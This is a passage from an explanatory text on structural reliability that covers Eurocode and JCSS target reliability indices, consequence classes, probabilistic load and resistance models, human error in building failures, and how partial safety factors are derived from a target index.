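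| High | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The categories do not match exactly because the 1998 ISO table has four consequence levels, and the one for small consequences does not appear here.

The targets for serviceability are far lower because failures such as a sagging floor rarely kill anyone. For damage that remains after the load is removed, such as a permanent crack, the JCSS recommends an annual β of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.3 as the relative cost of safety falls. Holický and colleagues recommend 1.5 over the working life, which is about a 7% chance of exceeding the serviceability limit. Where the structure recovers after the load is removed, they recommend 0, which is a 50% chance.

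### Converting between one year and fifty

EN 1990 presents its one-year and fifty-year values as the same level of safety. An annual β of 4.7 is a failure probability of 0.0000013. Over fifty years the simplest estimate is

50 × 0.0000013 = 0.000065

which corresponds to a β of 3.8. Multiplying slightly overstates the result, since a building that has already collapsed can't collapse again, but at probabilities this small the error is negligible. The other two pairs match less well. An annual 4.2 converts to 3.2 where EN 1990 has 3.3, and an annual 5.2 converts to 4.4 where it has 4.3.

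The multiplication is only right if the chance of failure in each year is independent of the other years. Snowfall is close to independent from year to year, but the strength of a beam is not, since a beam made of weak steel is as weak in its fiftieth winter as in its first. Suppose one beam in a million is so weak that it fails in its first year, and the rest last all fifty years. The failure probability is 1 in a million over the first year and also 1 in a million over fifty years. Multiplying by fifty would give 50 in a million, because it counts the same weak beam fifty times.

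Holický and colleagues handle partial dependence with the formula

pₙ = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(n/k)

where p₁ is the annual failure probability, n is the number of years, and k is the number of years that behave as a single trial. With k = 1 every year is independent, and an annual β of 4.7 becomes 3.8 over fifty years. They suggest a k of 5 to 10 where the main load is one that stays in place for years at a time, such as the contents of a building. With k = 10 the fifty-year β is 4.4. With k = 50 it remains 4.7, because the fifty years amount to one trial. They consider this last case relevant to masonry, underground structures and the foundations of bridges, where strength and permanent weight matter more than changing loads.

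Vrouwenvelder suggested in 2002 that a fifty-year β of 3.8 is better read as an annual 4.5 than 4.7, and Holický and colleagues repeat the suggestion. An annual 4.5 is a failure probability of 3.4 in a million, which would make EN 1990 about four times stricter than the JCSS for ordinary buildings instead of ten times. For a structure governed entirely by its strength and weight, the JCSS target could be the stricter one, because its annual 4.2 would still be 4.2 over fifty years, compared with 3.8 in EN 1990.

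For serviceability, assuming that failures in different years are independent gives implausible results. An annual β of 1.3 corresponds to a failure probability of about 10%, which over fifty independent years gives a 99% chance of at least one failure. Holický and colleagues call the assumption questionable here and think partial dependence would give more reasonable figures.

In the stadium study, however, Holicky and colleagues treat the years as independent where snow, wind or traffic governs the risk, and they say the approximation stays good even when failures in different years are fairly strongly related. The formula matters most when an engineer wants to compare targets from two documents. An engineer checking a design can avoid it by using annual statistics with the annual target, or fifty-year statistics with the fifty-year target, though the two routes may not give the same answer.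 *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports calculations for a large set of designs. On average the designs exceeded the lifetime target, with a lot of scatter, and the calculations showed the annual requirement to be conservative.

### How a consequence class changes a design

Designers account for the consequence class by multiplying the partial factors on loads by a consequence factor, KFI. In the first-generation EN 1990, KFI is 0.9 for CC1, 1.0 for CC2 and 1.1 for CC3.

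The roof beam from the first section shows the effect. Its design load effect of 142 kNm is for CC2. The table gives the weakest beam that passes the check in each class, assuming a partial factor of 1.15 on strength and a coefficient of variation of 0.1 for resistance.

| Class | KFI | Design load effect (kNm) | Average resistance needed (kNm) | Fifty-year β | EN 1990 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
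| CC1 | 0.9 | 128 | 176 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| CC2 | 1.0 | 142 | 196 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| CC3 | 1.1 | 156 | 215 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Making the beam 10% stronger cuts its failure probability to roughly a tenth, which is about the step between neighbouring classes in EN 1990. The match is close partly because the example has one load and simple distributions, and real members vary more.

Bygningsreglementet's *Nationalt anneks til Eurocode 0* (2024), the Danish national annex to the first-generation EN 1990, applies the factors 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 only to loads that make failure more likely. For CC1, it keeps the factor at 1.0 when the designer checks whether a structure might tip over, and for structures that hold back soil or rest in it.

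The consequence class also determines who must check the design. In Denmark the designer always checks their own work. A CC3 structure also needs a check by somebody who took no part in its design. The most serious CC3 structures, such as homes and offices with more than fifteen storeys, need a further check by a third party with no financial or organisational tie to the designers. These checks are meant to catch mistakes, which the load factor can do little about.

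The 2023 edition of EN 1990 moves the consequence factor into the main table of partial factors. The committee did this to make the factor's use clearer, according to *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (Formichi, 2025), a set of slides by the chair of the subcommittee responsible for the standard.

### The severity of a failure

β depends only on the probability that the limit state function g falls below zero, so a member whose strength is 2% too low counts the same as one whose strength is 40% too low. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, object that this treats slight local yielding and complete collapse as the same event. They compare β with value-at-risk in finance, which gives the chance of losing more than a certain amount and leaves out how much more. Many banks and regulators now prefer the average loss beyond that point.

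Their proposal does something similar for structures. They simulate the member many times, keep the cases in which g is negative and average the shortfall. Dividing this average by the standard deviation of g gives a number without units, written E*. If g follows a normal distribution, E* depends only on β:

E* = φ(β) / Φ(−β) − β

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. They then work backwards. Given the E* of the actual member, they find the β that would produce it in a normal distribution and call this the severity-aware index, βS. For a member whose g is normal, the two indices are equal.

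In Leblouba and colleagues' main example, the resistance is fairly predictable and the live load is usually moderate, but there is a 1-in-2,000 chance that the load comes from a much heavier distribution, such as one for crowd surges. The ordinary β is 3.74, a failure probability of about 9 in 100,000. The average shortfall, E*, is 0.47 standard deviations, twice what a normal distribution with that β would give, and the severity-aware index is 1.28. If E* is above about 0.80, no normal distribution can match it and the index has no value, which they treat as a warning that the member has dangerous extreme cases.

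The example's limit state function already contains load factors of 1.2 and 1.6, so it counts some members as failed that the real loads would not break. The 3.74 therefore does not measure the probability of an actual collapse.

The new index also can't replace β, because E* contains no information about how often failures happen. In another of their examples, a member that fails 6% of the time, mostly by small amounts, has a βS of 2.72, while one that fails about 0.3% of the time has a βS of 2.67. An engineer who looked only at βS would prefer the member that fails about twenty times as often. For this reason, they present the index as a supplement to β.

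A larger shortfall in strength does not always cause a worse accident. A brittle column that is 1% too weak for its load kills as many people as one that is 40% too weak. The index is more useful where damage grows with the overload, as in a ductile frame that bends further the more it carries. The index also leaves out how many people are under the structure.

Structural codes account for consequences when they choose the target. CC3 exists because the failure of a grandstand is worse than the failure of a barn. The classes handle the manner of failure poorly. Vrouwenvelder says the role of the degree of warning is unclear in present codes. The American standard ASCE 7 is more explicit. The stadium study quotes its annual β of 4.4 for structures that put more than 2,500 lives at risk, which applies only if the failure is neither sudden nor likely to spread widely.

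### What is binding and who decides

The target indices in EN 1990 are mostly guidance. In the second-generation text, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the British edition, "shall" marks a strict requirement and "should" marks a strong recommendation from which a designer can depart for technical reasons. Designers are strictly required to achieve the required reliability by following the Eurocodes, but the text uses "should" for what to consider when choosing that level: possible deaths, injuries and economic losses, whether the structure would give warning before failing, public aversion to failure, and the cost of reducing the risk. The detailed guidance on target levels is in Annex C, which is informative, meaning that it offers advice and sets no requirements.

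Formichi describes 3.8 as a "central" reference value and says that national authorities are responsible for choosing the target. They do this in the national annex, and only where a note in the text allows it. Those places include the clauses on choosing a reliability level and on consequence classes, and the clause in Annex C on the criterion for reliability-based design. If a country makes no choice, the default in the standard applies. If there is no default, the relevant authority can decide, or the parties to a project can agree a value. A country can also decide whether to apply the informative annexes.

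Denmark has used this freedom. Its annex gives Annex B of the first-generation standard, which contains the table of target indices, the status of a requirement, and replaces the values in it:

| Class | EN 1990, annual β | Denmark, annual β | Failures allowed in Denmark, relative to EN 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | about 5 times |
| CC2 | 4.7 | 4.3 | about 7 times |
| CC3 | 5.2 | 4.7 | about 13 times |

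The Danish value for ordinary buildings is close to the JCSS's 4.2. The annex also prescribes which type of probability distribution to use for each quantity when calculating β for CC2, so two engineers checking the same building should get comparable answers. EN 1990's own targets might come from different assumptions, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

Danish designers also use different load factors. For the roof in the first section, with moments of 40, 30 and 10 kNm from weight, snow and wind, the recommended factors gave 108 kNm. The Danish ones give

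1.0 × 40 + 1.5 × 30 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 89.5 kNm

The lower figure does not by itself make Danish roofs weaker, because countries also choose the factors that reduce the strength of materials.

Countries also decide which structures belong in each class. Denmark puts a block of flats in CC3 if its top floor is more than 12 metres above the ground, and treats a silo as CC3 near other buildings and CC1 far from them.

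These targets get their legal force from national law and contracts. The standards bodies of 34 countries belong to CEN, whose internal rules oblige them to adopt each European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. This obligation does not directly bind builders. In Denmark, the annex applies to work covered by the building regulations, and other parties can adopt it by reference. BSI, the British standards body, warns that complying with a British Standard does not exempt anyone from legal obligations.

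ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), is intended as a basis for the committees that write national and international codes, so it applies less directly to individual buildings. Its material on cost optimisation and life safety is in an informative annex. Under the standard, structures with potentially extreme consequences, such as nuclear power plants, need specific adaptations of its principles. ISO confirmed the 2015 edition without revision in May 2026.

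### The second-generation Eurocodes

The 2023 edition of EN 1990 adds two consequence classes, CC0 for the lowest consequences and CC4 above CC3. Designers can use the Eurocodes or an alternative for CC0, and a March 2024 draft amendment from CEN gives towers and masts in uninhabited areas as an example of that class. Formichi also lists fuller guidance in Annex C to help national bodies set their targets, and a new Annex B on managing the quality of design and construction. Countries still choose their own targets. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of target levels and load factors for the second generation of Eurocodes as still under way.

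In December 2025, CEN approved an amendment that adds rules for towers, silos, crane supports and coastal structures. It published the combined text in March 2026 as EN 1990-1:2023+A1:2026. National bodies must adopt the new text as a national standard by September 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by March 2028. A separate part, EN 1990-2, covers assessing existing structures.

In the United Kingdom, BSI will withdraw the first-generation Eurocodes on 30 March 2028. Until then the older text applies by default, but the relevant authority or a project's specification can override this default. BSI allows engineers to combine the new EN 1990 with older Eurocodes during the changeover, but they should do so only if satisfied that the result meets the minimum reliability set by the first generation and its British annexes.

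## What the calculated failure probability includes and leaves out

A target reliability index limits the calculated failure probability, which depends on assumptions about how loads and strengths vary. Two engineers can agree on a design, its test results and the target, and still disagree about whether the design passes because they make different assumptions.

### One rod, two failure probabilities

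Suppose tests on a type of steel rod give an average strength of 1, in any convenient unit, with a coefficient of variation V (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.15. The rod carries a fixed load of 0.5, so it fails if its strength is 0.5 or less. If strength follows a normal distribution,

β = (1 − 0.5) / 0.15 = 3.33

and the failure probability is about 1 in 2,300.

A normal distribution allows strengths below zero, which cannot occur. Engineers therefore often choose a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the strength is normal. For the same mean and V, the logarithm has a standard deviation of √ln(1 + 0.15²) = 0.1492 and a mean of −0.1492²/2 = −0.0111. The logarithm of the load is −0.6931, so

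β = (−0.0111 + 0.6931) / 0.1492 = 4.57

and the failure probability is about 1 in 410,000. The mean and variance have not changed, yet the rod is now about 180 times less likely to fail. Where safety has a normal cost, the first result misses even the JCSS's annual target for minor consequences, which is 3.7. The second meets its 4.4 for large consequences.

Ordinary testing can't settle which engineer is right. The 5% fractile, which the code uses as the characteristic strength, is 0.75 under the normal distribution and 0.77 under the lognormal. The two curves separate clearly only at much lower strengths. One rod in 1,000 is weaker than 0.54 under the normal distribution and 0.62 under the lognormal. Even if the normal distribution is correct, a laboratory that breaks 100 rods has only a 4% chance of finding one weaker than 0.5, so it would need to break thousands. *Annex D* of the JCSS's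 Probabilistic Model Code, which covers interpreting the code's results, says that identifying the type of distribution takes an unrealistic amount of data, although the calculated result may be very sensitive to that choice.

Loads have the same problem at the high end. Hasofer found that a Pareto distribution described the heaviest loads in floor surveys well. Corotis and Doshi later compared normal, lognormal and gamma distributions with data from five major surveys. They found the gamma distribution realistic, and for offices it predicted the observed loads very well up to the level that one measurement in 1,000 exceeds.

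Beyond that level, the two formulas give very different answers. Suppose the load on a floor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding some value. With an exponential tail, which a gamma distribution approaches at high loads, the chance of exceeding twice that value is about 1 in a million. With a Pareto tail that has an exponent of 4, it is 1 in 16,000. The choice of formula also changes the calculated safety of finished designs. *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* reports sensitivity analyses in which the reliability of Eurocode ultimate limit state checks depended strongly on the statistical models.

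### The contents of the Probabilistic Model Code

The JCSS deals with this by standardising the models along with the targets. It recommends calculating Pf from standard types of distribution, with a standard treatment of model error and limited data. An engineer can use another distribution in special situations, but must first test it against representative observations.

The online edition, JCSS (2023), has three main parts. The basis of design contains the definitions, the target indices and the annexes. The load models cover self-weight, floor loads, car parks, snow, wind, temperature, waves, earthquakes, impact and fire. The resistance models cover concrete, steel, timber, soil and masonry, along with fatigue and errors in dimensions and in engineers' formulas. The JCSS calls the document a first attempt and intends it for engineers who design directly by probability and for background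 calculations behind ordinary codes.

The table gives some of the models from the JCSS chapters *Static Properties of Structural Steel (Rolled Sections)*, *Live Load* and *Snow Load*.

| Quantity | Distribution | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Yield strength of structural steel | Lognormal | V = 0.07 |
| Ultimate strength of structural steel | Lognormal | V = 0.04 |
| Long-lasting office floor load, such as furniture | Gamma | Mean 0.5 kN/m², changing about every 5 years |
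| Short-lived office floor load, such as a crowd | Exponential | Mean 0.2 kN/m², about every 4 months for 1 to 3 days |
| Heaviest snow on the ground in a year | Gamma | From local weather records |
| Effect of roof slope and wind on the snow | Beta | V = 0.15 |

A load of 0.5 kN/m² is about 50 kilograms on each square metre. The gamma distribution has no negative values and a long upper tail, and the beta distribution stays between two fixed limits.

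The average strength of steel is higher than its specified strength because mills aim above the minimum. The JCSS estimates this average by multiplying the specified strength by a factor between e^(1.5V) and e^(2V), then subtracting 20 megapascals (MPa) because mill tests load the steel faster than a building does. For steel with a specified strength of 355 MPa, the average is between 374 and 388 MPa.

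These numbers depend on the population of steel they describe. The value of 0.07 comes mainly from European studies, and the JCSS notes that engineers in the United States and Canada have used values about 50% higher. For the roof beam from the first section, with an average resistance of 200 kNm and all the scatter in resistance coming from the steel, the European value gives a β of 4.9. The higher value gives a β of 3.9, which makes the failure probability about 100 times higher. When mills sell steel that fails the tests for a high grade as a lower grade, the lower grade contains two populations and has a higher average strength and considerably more scatter.

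The code treats the error in a design formula as another random quantity, the ratio of a member's actual strength to its predicted strength. If the formula for the roof beam is right on average but has a scatter of 10%, the standard deviation of the resistance rises from 20 to about 28 kNm. β then falls from 4.0 to 3.1, and the failure probability rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 9 in 10,000. Leaving out this error can therefore make the calculated failure probability almost thirty times smaller.

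### Probabilities as degrees of belief

With the models fixed, engineers can at least calculate the same failure probability for the same design. The JCSS considers three interpretations of this probability in Annex D.

The JCSS rejects a frequentist reading of Pf for structural design. That reading treats Pf as a prediction about many similar structures, so if 100,000 office buildings each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing each year, about ten would fail in ten years. The JCSS objects that this reading requires a lot of data and a world that doesn't change, whereas the real data are scarce and often generic. It still accepts the conditional statement that a structure has this failure probability if the assumed distributions are right.

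Under a purely formal interpretation, Pf has no meaning outside the procedure. A probabilistic code only needs to produce, on average, the same designs as its successful predecessors. A committee that assumed more scatter in the loads and raised the permitted failure probability to match would produce an equivalent code. The formal interpretation is enough for calibration to past practice but not for cost optimisation, because multiplying the cost of a collapse by Pf has no economic meaning if Pf is only a score.

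The JCSS wants its models to support optimisation, so it interprets probability in the Bayesian sense, as a degree of belief based on the available evidence. It claims only that careful analyses will be right on average over many decisions, as long as their judgements are not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. In any one case, the calculated value could be above or below the real frequency.

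Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, a collection of his work on structural reliability, explains why a single building calls for this interpretation. Once a beam is installed, its strength is a fixed number that nobody knows. If the engineer knows only the average and scatter for beams of its type, the roof beam has a failure probability of 3 in 100,000. The probability would fall to about 1 in 20 million if measurements showed that this beam could bear exactly 180 kNm, and rise to about 1 in 2,300 if they showed 150 kNm, even though only the engineer's knowledge had changed.

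The Bayesian approach also gives a rule for combining the code's general figures with local measurements. The JCSS suggests giving its steel statistics the weight of about 50 measurements. If the code predicts an average strength of 380 MPa and ten tests on the steel for one building average 350, the updated estimate is

(50 × 380 + 10 × 350) / 60 = 375 MPa

For snow, it suggests giving data from a similar weather station the weight of only three observations. If that station's yearly maximum averages 1.0 kN/m² and the maximums from ten winters at the site average 0.7, the updated estimate is about 0.77, close to the site's own average.

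The JCSS expects critics to object that this leaves room for personal opinion. It answers that the figures come from a large group of experts, and that judgement is unavoidable when data are scarce, so it is better to make that judgement explicit. To prevent a consistent bias, it relies on calibration to common practice. But calibration fits the target to the models without comparing the calculated probabilities with a count of real collapses, so it can't show whether a calculated failure probability of 1 in 100,000 is right even to within a factor of ten.

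### Human error

Calculated failure probabilities differ from observed failure frequencies mainly because the calculation leaves out most of what causes buildings to fail. The JCSS targets cover only the structure as designed and exclude human error, ignorance and non-structural causes. They also assume that somebody supervises the design and construction to prevent serious mistakes. The JCSS names such mistakes, which engineers call gross errors, as one of the main reasons for the difference.

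According to Thoft-Christensen, gross errors cause the vast majority of structural failures. They include confusing kilograms with newtons, installing 20 mm reinforcing bars instead of 40 mm ones, missing a soft layer of soil, and turning a home into a public library. The last one is serious because the average long-lasting floor load, according to the JCSS, is 0.3 kN/m² in a home and 1.7 kN/m² in a library.

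He argues that a gross error replaces the distribution with another one, which makes it different from an unusually low strength or high load. In his example, a steel member has an average strength of 380 MPa and an average stress of 230 MPa, with standard deviations of 25 and 43 MPa. Its β is 3.02 and its failure probability is 0.13%. If the builder uses a lower grade of steel by mistake, the average strength falls to 280 MPa, β falls to 1.00 and the failure probability rises to 16%, or about 1 in 6. Thoft-Christensen warns that the numbers are arbitrary, but they show how quickly errors can dominate the total. Suppose the calculated probability is 1 in 100,000, one member in 1,000 contains an error this serious, and one in six of those fails. Errors then cause about 17 failures per 100,000 members, in addition to the 1 calculated.

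Larger safety factors help only a little with this kind of mistake. In his example, making the member 7% stronger cuts the calculated failure probability from 0.13% to 0.02%, but the failure probability of the member with the wrong steel falls only from 16% to 8%.

Some failures happen because nobody in the profession yet understands the danger. Thoft-Christensen gives metal fatigue, brittle fracture and the decay of concrete made with high-alumina cement as past examples. Checking cannot catch such mistakes, because the checkers don't understand the danger either. However, most gross errors are preventable. He reports a study of 120 building failures in which more than 60% were due to lack of experience, and a poor grasp of the relevant design concepts was the major cause of about half.

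### Surveys of real failures

In 1976, Matousek and Schneider of ETH Zurich published a study of 800 failures from insurance records. They concluded that effective checks could have prevented many of them, according to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse. A smaller study, *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures*, examined 23 major accidents and found that human error was the main cause.

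Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch databases. One was built from reports in a construction newspaper, one from awards in construction disputes and one from a confidential reporting system. The percentages are shares of the cases in which the type of error was known.

| Source | Cases | Type known | Design error | Construction error | Combination | Error in use | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
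| Newspaper | 401 | 273 | 16% | 43% | 16% | 8% | 17% |
| Arbitration | 151 | 136 | 34% | 33% | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| Confidential reports | 189 | 189 | 65% | 35% | – | – | – |

Errors account for 83% of the newspaper cases and 93% of the arbitration cases. Failures of the kind that β describes could appear only in the "other" column, which includes faulty materials and events beyond anyone's control. Errors account for all the confidential reports because the system collects only errors. In 84% of those reports the error caused no damage, usually because somebody caught it in time.

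The other two sources also have biases. Newspapers prefer dramatic collapses, and Terwel and colleagues consider newspaper data less reliable. Arbitration cases arise because one party claims that another is at fault. The 741 cases are also a small sample, since by one estimate 20,000 building mistakes are made in the Netherlands each year, though not all lead to failure. The surveys are good evidence that errors cause most reported failures, but they give no failure rate because nobody counted the structures that didn't fail.

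### Observed and calculated risk

Calculated collapse rates are hard to compare with observed ones because, as Thoft-Christensen notes, many countries don't require reports of collapses that injure nobody. Deaths are easier to count. In Britain in the early 1970s, structural failures killed about 14 people a year, roughly half of them in completed structures. Thoft-Christensen puts the average risk at about 1 in 10 million per person per year.

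The targets imply a similar figure if one assumes, as Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder do for ordinary buildings, that a collapse kills a given occupant 3% of the time. An annual β of 4.2, the JCSS target for an office, then gives a risk of death of

0.000013 × 0.03 = 0.0000004

or 4 in 10 million. EN 1990's target of 4.7 gives 0.4 in 10 million. The observed risk lies between them.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the observed deaths include those caused by errors and the calculated ones do not. If errors caused four-fifths of the deaths, the risk from ordinary variation in loads and strengths would be 0.2 in 10 million, a twentieth of the figure from the JCSS target. Buildings without errors would then be much safer than the calculation suggests, perhaps because walls and neighbouring members share the load. The 3% is also a rough estimate, and nobody designed British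 buildings of that period to these targets. The comparison shows that the total risk is low, but it cannot confirm the calculated failure probability of any particular design.

### Checking, accidents and robustness

Codes manage the excluded risks mainly through procedures. Thoft-Christensen distinguishes quality control of materials, which reduces the scatter in strength and therefore affects the calculated β, from checks for gross errors, which do not affect it. He considers such measures at least as important to safety as the size of the partial factors.

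Denmark's rules require stricter independent checking of designs when failure would have worse consequences, and Annex B of the first-generation EN 1990 recommends a similar scale for inspection on construction sites. Under that scale, builders can inspect their own work in the lowest class, ordinary structures need inspection under the organisation's own procedures, and the highest class needs an outside inspector.

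A collapse in Maastricht in 2003 shows what these checks are for. Five balconies on a new apartment building fell and killed two people. Late design changes had moved a supporting column towards the edge of the balcony slabs for appearance and had made the lowest slab thinner to save money. The column now stood on a narrow concrete ridge. When cracks appeared, the builders added a steel support, but the ridge later broke, the columns above it had nothing to stand on and all five balconies came down. A criminal court fined the engineer of record €22,500 because the ridge had not been adequately checked and the cracks had not been investigated further.

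Other rules deal with foreseeable accidents. EN 1990 treats fires, explosions and vehicle impacts as accidental design situations, where the designer assumes the event has happened and checks whether the structure survives it. The designer then uses everyday values for the other loads, without the usual increases, because a severe fire is unlikely to coincide with record snow. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), covers the reliability requirements for accidents and earthquakes as well as for normal use.

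Codes require structures to be robust against unforeseen accidents, meaning that damage should not be out of proportion to its cause. The JCSS's *Annex A* includes human error among the possible causes but leaves out terrorism and war, on the grounds that a sufficiently destructive act can defeat any design. It lists five ways to limit the harm from an accident: prevent it, shield the structure from it, make the structure strong enough to resist it, limit how far the damage spreads, or reduce the consequences of a collapse. Adding enough strength is usually extremely expensive, so robustness rules concentrate on limiting the spread.

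One common method is to tie beams, floors and columns together and to use members that bend a long way before they break. Another is to assume that a column or beam has vanished, for whatever reason, and to check that the rest of the structure can carry normal loads until it is repaired. The reliability required of the damaged structure depends on how likely the loss is. If the limit on a building's probability of collapse is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the probability that an unforeseen event destroys a column is 1 in 1,000 each year, the remaining structure may fail in at most 1 in 100 of those cases. The Maastricht balconies would have failed this check, since the loss of one support brought down all five.

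The JCSS recommends assuming the loss of a member for unusual structures, especially those with new materials or design concepts, because unexpected causes of failure are more likely there. For conventional structures, it considers it more economical to address each danger directly, for example with sprinklers against fire and quality assurance against errors. Nobody can calculate the chance of an unforeseen event with any confidence, so assuming the loss of a member works best as a rule that applies whatever the calculated failure probability is. The European Commission's *Just published* (2024) announced a JRC report with new proposals for robustness rules, intended as a basis for a common European approach.

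### Using β to rank designs

Even if Pf doesn't predict how often buildings fall down, β can still be useful for comparing designs. If engineers use the same models for every design, and errors are equally common across designs, the one with the higher β should be safer. On this view, a code needs a consistent scale more than an accurate prediction. Thoft-Christensen takes this position on the Nordic targets, saying that engineers should treat them as notional probabilities, not frequencies.

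However, the ranking depends on the models. A second rod, for comparison, has the same average strength of 1 as the rod from the start of this section, but less scatter and less margin. Its V is 0.10 and its load is 0.64.

| Assumed distribution of strength | β of first rod (V = 0.15, load 0.5) | β of second rod (V = 0.10, load 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| Lognormal | 4.57 | 4.42 |

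The second rod is safer if strengths are normal, and the first is safer if they are lognormal. Standardising the distribution makes every engineer choose the same rod, but not necessarily the safer one. The risk of choosing the less safe rod is greatest when comparing different materials, because the standard distribution for steel may be accurate while the one for timber is not.

Errors are also unlikely to be equally common in every design. Suppose a complicated design has a calculated failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, while a simple design has a calculated failure probability of 5 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error. If a sixth of the errors lead to failure, the complicated design fails about 18 times in 100,000 and the simple one about 7 times, although the complicated design has the higher β. Thoft-Christensen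 applies the same reasoning to design codes. He thinks longer and more scientific rules increase the risk of major errors, so a simpler code can be better even if its β values are slightly less uniform.

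## Deriving a partial factor from a target index

A target index of 3.8 applies to a whole member under its load, but different committees set the factors a designer uses. The committee for reinforcing steel does not know whether a bar will carry loads from snow, wind or bookshelves, nor does the committee for snow know whether the roof will be steel or timber. The design value method lets them work separately by giving loads and resistance fixed shares of β in advance.

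### Splitting β between load and resistance

If the resistance R and the load effect E are independent and normal, a member meets the target when

μR − μE ≥ β × √(σR² + σE²)

The square root mixes the two sides together. To separate them, rewrite it as αR × σR + αE × σE, where

αR = σR / √(σR² + σE²) and αE = σE / √(σR² + σE²)

These are the sensitivity factors. Their squares add up to 1, and each square is that side's share of the total variance. Moving the load terms to the right gives

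μR − αR × β × σR ≥ μE + αE × β × σE

The left side is the design resistance Rd and the right side is the design load effect Ed, so this is the check Ed ≤ Rd that designers already use.

For the roof beam from the first section, σR is 20 kNm and σE is 15 kNm, so the sensitivity factors are 0.8 and 0.6. With a β of 4.0, the design resistance and the design load effect are both 136 kNm, which is the most likely failure point found earlier.

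However, each sensitivity factor still depends on both standard deviations. Köhler gives the example of a rod in tension, with a coefficient of variation V of 0.10 for strength and 0.34 for load. For a target index of 3.8, the sensitivity factors are about 0.62 for resistance and 0.79 for load, so the load matters more here. To find these factors, he has to solve the whole reliability problem, which already gives him the size of the rod.

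The first-generation standard, BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), therefore replaces the exact sensitivity factors with fixed ones, 0.8 for resistance and −0.7 for the load effect. The minus sign only indicates that a high load is unfavourable. With β = 3.8,

P(R ≤ Rd) = Φ(−0.8 × 3.8) = Φ(−3.04) = 0.0012

P(E > Ed) = Φ(−0.7 × 3.8) = Φ(−2.66) = 0.0039

About 1 member in 850 is weaker than its design resistance, and the load effect has about 1 chance in 256 of exceeding its design value in fifty years. The target failure probability is about 72 in a million, higher than the product of these two probabilities, which is about 5 in a million. It is higher because it also includes failures where the strength is only a little low and the load is extremely high, or where the strength is extremely low and the load is only a little high.

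When several loads act together, only the leading one gets the full sensitivity factor of 0.7. BSI multiplies the factor for each of the others by 0.4, giving 0.28, so each of their design values has about a 14% chance of being exceeded.

### Where the fixed factors hold

The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13 instead of 1, and the excess leaves a small reserve. For normal variables, a member that only just passes the check has

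β = 3.8 × (0.8 × αR + 0.7 × αE)

where αR and αE are the exact sensitivity factors, both taken as positive. According to Köhler, König and colleagues made similar calculations in 1981, and EN 1990 adopted their results.

Because of the reserve, the roof beam narrowly fails the check even though its β of 4.0 is above the target of 3.8. Its design resistance is 200 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 20 = 139.2 kNm, and its design load effect is 100 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 15 = 139.9 kNm.

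The reserve runs out when one side varies much more than the other.

| σE/σR | Exact αR | Exact αE | β of a member that just passes | Failure probability over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 3.4 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.75 (roof beam) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 1.8 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,200 |
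| 7.6 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 1 in 830 |

By this formula, members meet the target only when σE/σR is between about 0.4 and 1.8. Köhler's limits are slightly wider. They are exact factors of up to 0.956 for resistance and 0.9 for load, at which the formula gives a β of about 3.7. BSI accepts the fixed values over a much wider range of σE/σR, from 0.16 to 7.6. At 7.6, a member that just passes is about 17 times more likely to fail than the target allows.

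Outside that range, BSI uses 1.0 for the side with the larger standard deviation and 0.4 for the other, which raises β to about 4.0 at both ends of the range. These values would also have met the target well inside the range, so the dip to 3.0 comes from where the committee chose to switch from one pair of values to the other.

Few members have a σE/σR ratio close to 7.6. Suppose the resistance of a steel member has a V of 0.07, the snow load has a V of 0.30, and the average resistance is twice the average load effect. The ratio is 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1, and β is about 3.0. The fixed factors work well enough for most ordinary members, and worst where a very variable load acts on a very predictable material.

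### Factors for steel and concrete

For a lognormal resistance with a V below about 0.2, BSI gives the design value as

Rd = μR × exp(−0.8 × β × V_R)

where V_R is the coefficient of variation of the whole resistance. It combines the scatter of the material (V_f), of the dimensions (V_g) and of the error in the design formula (V_m):

V_R = √(V_m² + V_g² + V_f²)

The designer starts from the characteristic strength, the 5% fractile, which lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average on the logarithmic scale. That step accounts only for the scatter of the material, so it lowers the calculated resistance by exp(−1.645 × V_f). The partial factor has to supply the rest:

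γ = exp(0.8 × β × V_R − 1.645 × V_f)

A common set of assumptions for reinforcing steel is 0.025 for the formula, 0.05 for the dimensions and 0.04 for the steel itself. Then

V_R = √(0.025² + 0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.069

γ = exp(3.04 × 0.069 − 1.645 × 0.04) = 1.15

This is the factor for reinforcing steel in Eurocode 2, the concrete part of the Eurocodes (EN 1992). More than half of the variance comes from variation in the dimensions, mainly the depth at which the bars end up in the concrete. A bar that sits too close to the middle of a beam has less leverage, however strong the steel is.

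Variation in steel strength has little effect on the factor. If its V doubled to 0.08, the factor would rise only to 1.18, because the characteristic strength would also fall and account for most of the added variation. If the V of the dimensions doubled to 0.10, the factor would rise to 1.31, because the characteristic strength does not account for badly placed bars.

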